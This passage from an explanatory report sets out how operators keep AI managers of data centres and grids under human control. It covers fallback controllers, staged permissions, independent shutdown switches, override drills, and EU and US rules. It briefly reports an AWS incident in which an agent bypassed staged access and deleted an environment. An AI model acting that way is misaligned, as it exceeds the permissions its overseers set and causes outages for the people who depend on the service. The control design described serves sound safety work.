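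Rate limits can also block an urgent change, such as extra cooling when a training job takes thousands of chips to full power within seconds. An operator can partly avoid this by letting the AI add cooling quickly but remove it slowly. The limit should also apply to the machines as a group instead of to each agent. Otherwise ten agents, each within its own 1% limit, could together remove 10% of the machines in ten minutes.

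### A simple controller behind a complex one

In a 2001 paper, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a complex controller without proving it safe. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, well-understood controller serves as the fallback. A small decision program monitors the system and switches to the fallback before the system reaches a state from which the fallback can't recover it. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller is based on the older 747's control rules.

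The switch has to happen before the system reaches its safety limit. To find the right point, engineers look for a function V(*x*) of the measurements *x* that always decreases when the fallback is in control, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. They then choose a value *c* such that every state with V(*x*) below *c* is within the safety limits. The complex controller may run only while

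V(*x*) < *c*

If the switch happens in time, V can only fall afterwards, so the system can't cross a safety limit. Engineers also leave a margin for delays.

A server room gives a simpler version with a single measurement. Suppose the air must stay below 32 °C and can warm by 0.5 °C a minute if the AI makes a mistake. The decision program checks once a minute, and the fallback controller needs four minutes to bring in enough cooling. The latest safe switching temperature is

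32 − 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 29.5 °C

If the owner adds servers until the air can warm by 1 °C a minute, the switch has to happen by 27 °C. If the AI normally keeps the room at 28 °C to save energy, it could never run under this rule. Managers might keep the old threshold to avoid this, but a mistake could then take the room to 34.5 °C.

No threshold helps if the fallback lacks the capacity to run the plant, as in the earlier example of a site whose owner used the AI's savings to add servers. The fallback there has to include shutting down some servers, in an order the owner has chosen beforehand. Owners should check the fallback's capacity before each addition of servers, because a fallback that passed last year's test may be inadequate for the larger load.

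A Simplex system also depends on its sensors. If a thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the decision program will switch too late, however good the fallback is. The design is also hard to apply to operations agents, because nobody can write a function like V for an entire cloud service. A rough substitute is to let an agent change something only if staff have recently shown that they can restore it within a set time.

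### Staged write access and reversible actions

A company can also give an operations agent write access in stages and require evidence before each step. One possible sequence is:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read logs and measurements | Its diagnoses agree with what engineers later find |
| 2 | Write commands that nobody runs | Engineers would have run the same ones |
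| 3 | Run commands on a test copy | It repairs planted faults without forbidden changes |
| 4 | Run a few reversible commands on a small part of the live system | Separate software finds no harmful changes |
| 5 | Run those commands anywhere, within rate limits | Staff keep checking a sample |

The Chinese data centre in the Zhan experiment handed over its cooling units in similar stages.

A company can enforce the first stage physically. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in other countries prefer that a plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also recommends testing AI on dedicated test equipment and then on realistic copies before using it in a live plant.

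A good record at one stage can be weak evidence of how an agent will perform at the next. A run of 100 restarts without a failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and it is almost no evidence of how the agent handles deletions. The record also applies to only one version of the agent. A company that changes models every few months should in principle return each new model to an earlier stage, but it will be tempted to give it the old model's permissions. In the AWS outage of December 2025, the agent reportedly skipped the stages because it had the permissions of the engineer using it.

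Reversible actions make mistakes less harmful. For example, an agent could disable a database and keep the data for 30 days instead of deleting it, though this uses extra storage. But reversing an action can take time. AWS could restore the environment that its agent deleted, but the interruption lasted 13 hours. Reversal also doesn't undo consequences such as lost orders or heat damage. And the old version may have faults of its own. Knight Capital's staff restored old code that made the firm's losses worse.

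### Shutdown on a separate path

The last protection for the rack with 42 seconds to spare should be a thermometer or flow sensor wired directly to a switch that cuts the power. If the switch trips after 10 °C of warming, about 21 seconds have passed and another 21 remain for the power to fall. It works without the AI manager, the network or an operator's password. Industrial safety systems have long worked this way, and a trading firm's kill function serves a similar purpose.

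A shutdown switch fails as a safeguard if its control path isn't separate from the system it is meant to stop. AWS had a similar problem with its recovery tools in October 2025. Staff may also bypass a switch that has too often cut power to racks that were working normally. Even a correct shutdown can do harm elsewhere if customers depend on the service or if many sites disconnect from the grid at the same time.

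Backup power also has to cover the right equipment. If batteries keep the servers running while the cooling plant waits ten seconds for a generator to start, the rack warms by nearly 5 °C, out of a margin of 20 °C.

### Why staff must rehearse an override

The four times on the left of the override condition are guesses until staff measure them in a drill. Managers should look at the slowest results as well as the average. Suppose the time to harm is 15 minutes, and nine out of ten drills take 8 minutes each while the other takes 25. The average is 9.7 minutes, but one override in ten would have come too late.

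Drills also reveal expired passwords and fallback settings that nobody updated after a change to the plant. Each crew needs its own practice. If a plant has five crews and holds one drill a month, each crew takes part only every five months. Drills are safer in mild weather than in a heatwave, but mild-weather drills don't show whether the fallback can run the plant in hot weather. Staff could first test that in a simulator, then run a live drill on a hot day with some computing jobs ready to pause.

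US grid operators already have a comparable duty. A North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard requires them to rehearse the loss of their main control centre every year, record how long the move to backup facilities takes, and run the grid from there for at least two hours. The exercise shows whether the backup works, although it doesn't involve switching off AI.

Public examples of operators that regularly run without their AI are hard to find. The Luo experiment came close, since it alternated daily between the AI and ordinary rules and so used the fallback controller far more often than most drills would. But it was temporary, and staff did not practise choosing the settings themselves.

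### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, apart from bans, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

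Another law firm has published a consolidated text of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 14, a company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
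- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties cover much of what an override needs, but Article 14 sets no time limit. A stop button would seem to satisfy its wording even if nobody could press it within 42 seconds. A regulator could object, because the Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and that the oversight measures suit the risk. Article 14 also doesn't require companies to rehearse an override. Article 15 requires resilience against faults but mentions backup plans only as one way to achieve it.

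The duties for Annex III systems don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

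In late November 2026, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still gave December 2027 as the date and advised companies not to expect another delay. High-risk systems already in service by then will generally face the new duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. A company that installs an AI manager in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. It is unclear whether daily retraining, as in the Luo experiment, would count as a significant design change.

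### Whether a cooling optimiser is a safety component

Article 14 matters to most data centres only if their AI managers count as safety components. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed that term. A component now qualifies in one of two ways:

1. Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
2. Its failure would endanger them.

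The amended Act excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, efficiency and automation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on its draft guidelines, places AI on both sides of the line.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets or optimising a network |
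| Monitoring road traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic without directly changing its management |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Warning a grid control centre of a possible outage |
| Monitoring water pressure | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |

An AI manager that saves energy in a building with independent temperature protection is therefore probably not a safety component, because its stated purpose is efficiency and the protection would catch its mistakes. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, reports that systems which only improve performance, efficiency or cost are outside the category. The rule gives companies a reason to keep safety functions separate from the optimiser, which is also good engineering.

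The answer could change as the plant changes, even if nobody alters the software. If the owner removes spare cooling until only the AI's constant adjustments prevent overheating, a failure could endanger the equipment and perhaps the people nearby. It is uncertain whether damage to servers alone would be enough, because the definition covers both people and property, while the exception to the exclusion mentions only "health and safety".

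Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory text, complicates this further. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but that it doesn't need in order to function. By that description, an AI system looks less like a safety component the more a plant depends on it. The new exception suggests the opposite, and it should carry more weight because recitals are not binding.

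An AI manager could also be covered by the rules because of its other tasks. According to McCann FitzGerald, controlling or supervising a system with a safety function itself counts as a protective function under the draft. A program that optimises cooling and also supervises the automatic shutdowns for leaks might therefore be covered. Fixed rules for handling leaks probably wouldn't be, since rules written entirely by people generally don't count as AI under the Act.

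Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It treats anomaly detection as high-risk when the system supports decisions on critical grid functions, but not when the system flags anomalies for a human operator to check, although one program could do both. The Commission also argues that an outage-warning tool is not high-risk, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. That overlooks missed warnings, which contributed to the 2003 blackout.

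Even the final guidelines may not settle these questions. The European Commission (2026) says in the draft that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Guidance and law in the United States

CISA and its partners cover cooling optimisers more clearly than the EU does, but their advice is voluntary. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025. It concerns operational technology, meaning the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to:

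- limit the AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop;
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control;
- train staff to check the AI against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses;
- add AI failures, and ways to bypass the AI, to their emergency plans;
- log the AI's actions under an identity separate from any human user's;
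- ask vendors to let them switch off AI features.

The agencies also warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment manually. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

CISA gives no times for any of this. Keeping a person in the loop makes sense for a maintenance plan but would be useless for the rack with 42 seconds to spare. The agencies recognise part of the problem, cautioning that when AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators notice. A company could fill the gap by recording the time to harm for each action and requiring human approval only where the override condition holds.

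Texas has created an override that works independently of a data centre's owner. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, generally covers sites that use 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that allows their demand to be cut when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. This gives the grid another protection if a site's own software, such as Emerald AI's, fails to reduce demand as it is meant to.

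The law does more to protect the grid than the site. After a disconnection, the owner still needs backup power for both servers and cooling, or a safe way to shut them down together. Utilities also have to coordinate disconnections, because suddenly losing many large customers can disturb the grid, as the two events in Virginia showed.

In the US, certification applies to grid operators, not to the software they use. Operators earn their NERC certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education. NERC's training standards require many of them to practise emergencies in simulations. A utility can give these operators AI advice but can't fill their posts with uncertified staff. The certificate doesn't show whether an operator can spot a particular AI's mistakes. Technicians who run a data centre's cooling don't need the certificate, even at a site that uses as much electricity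 as a city.
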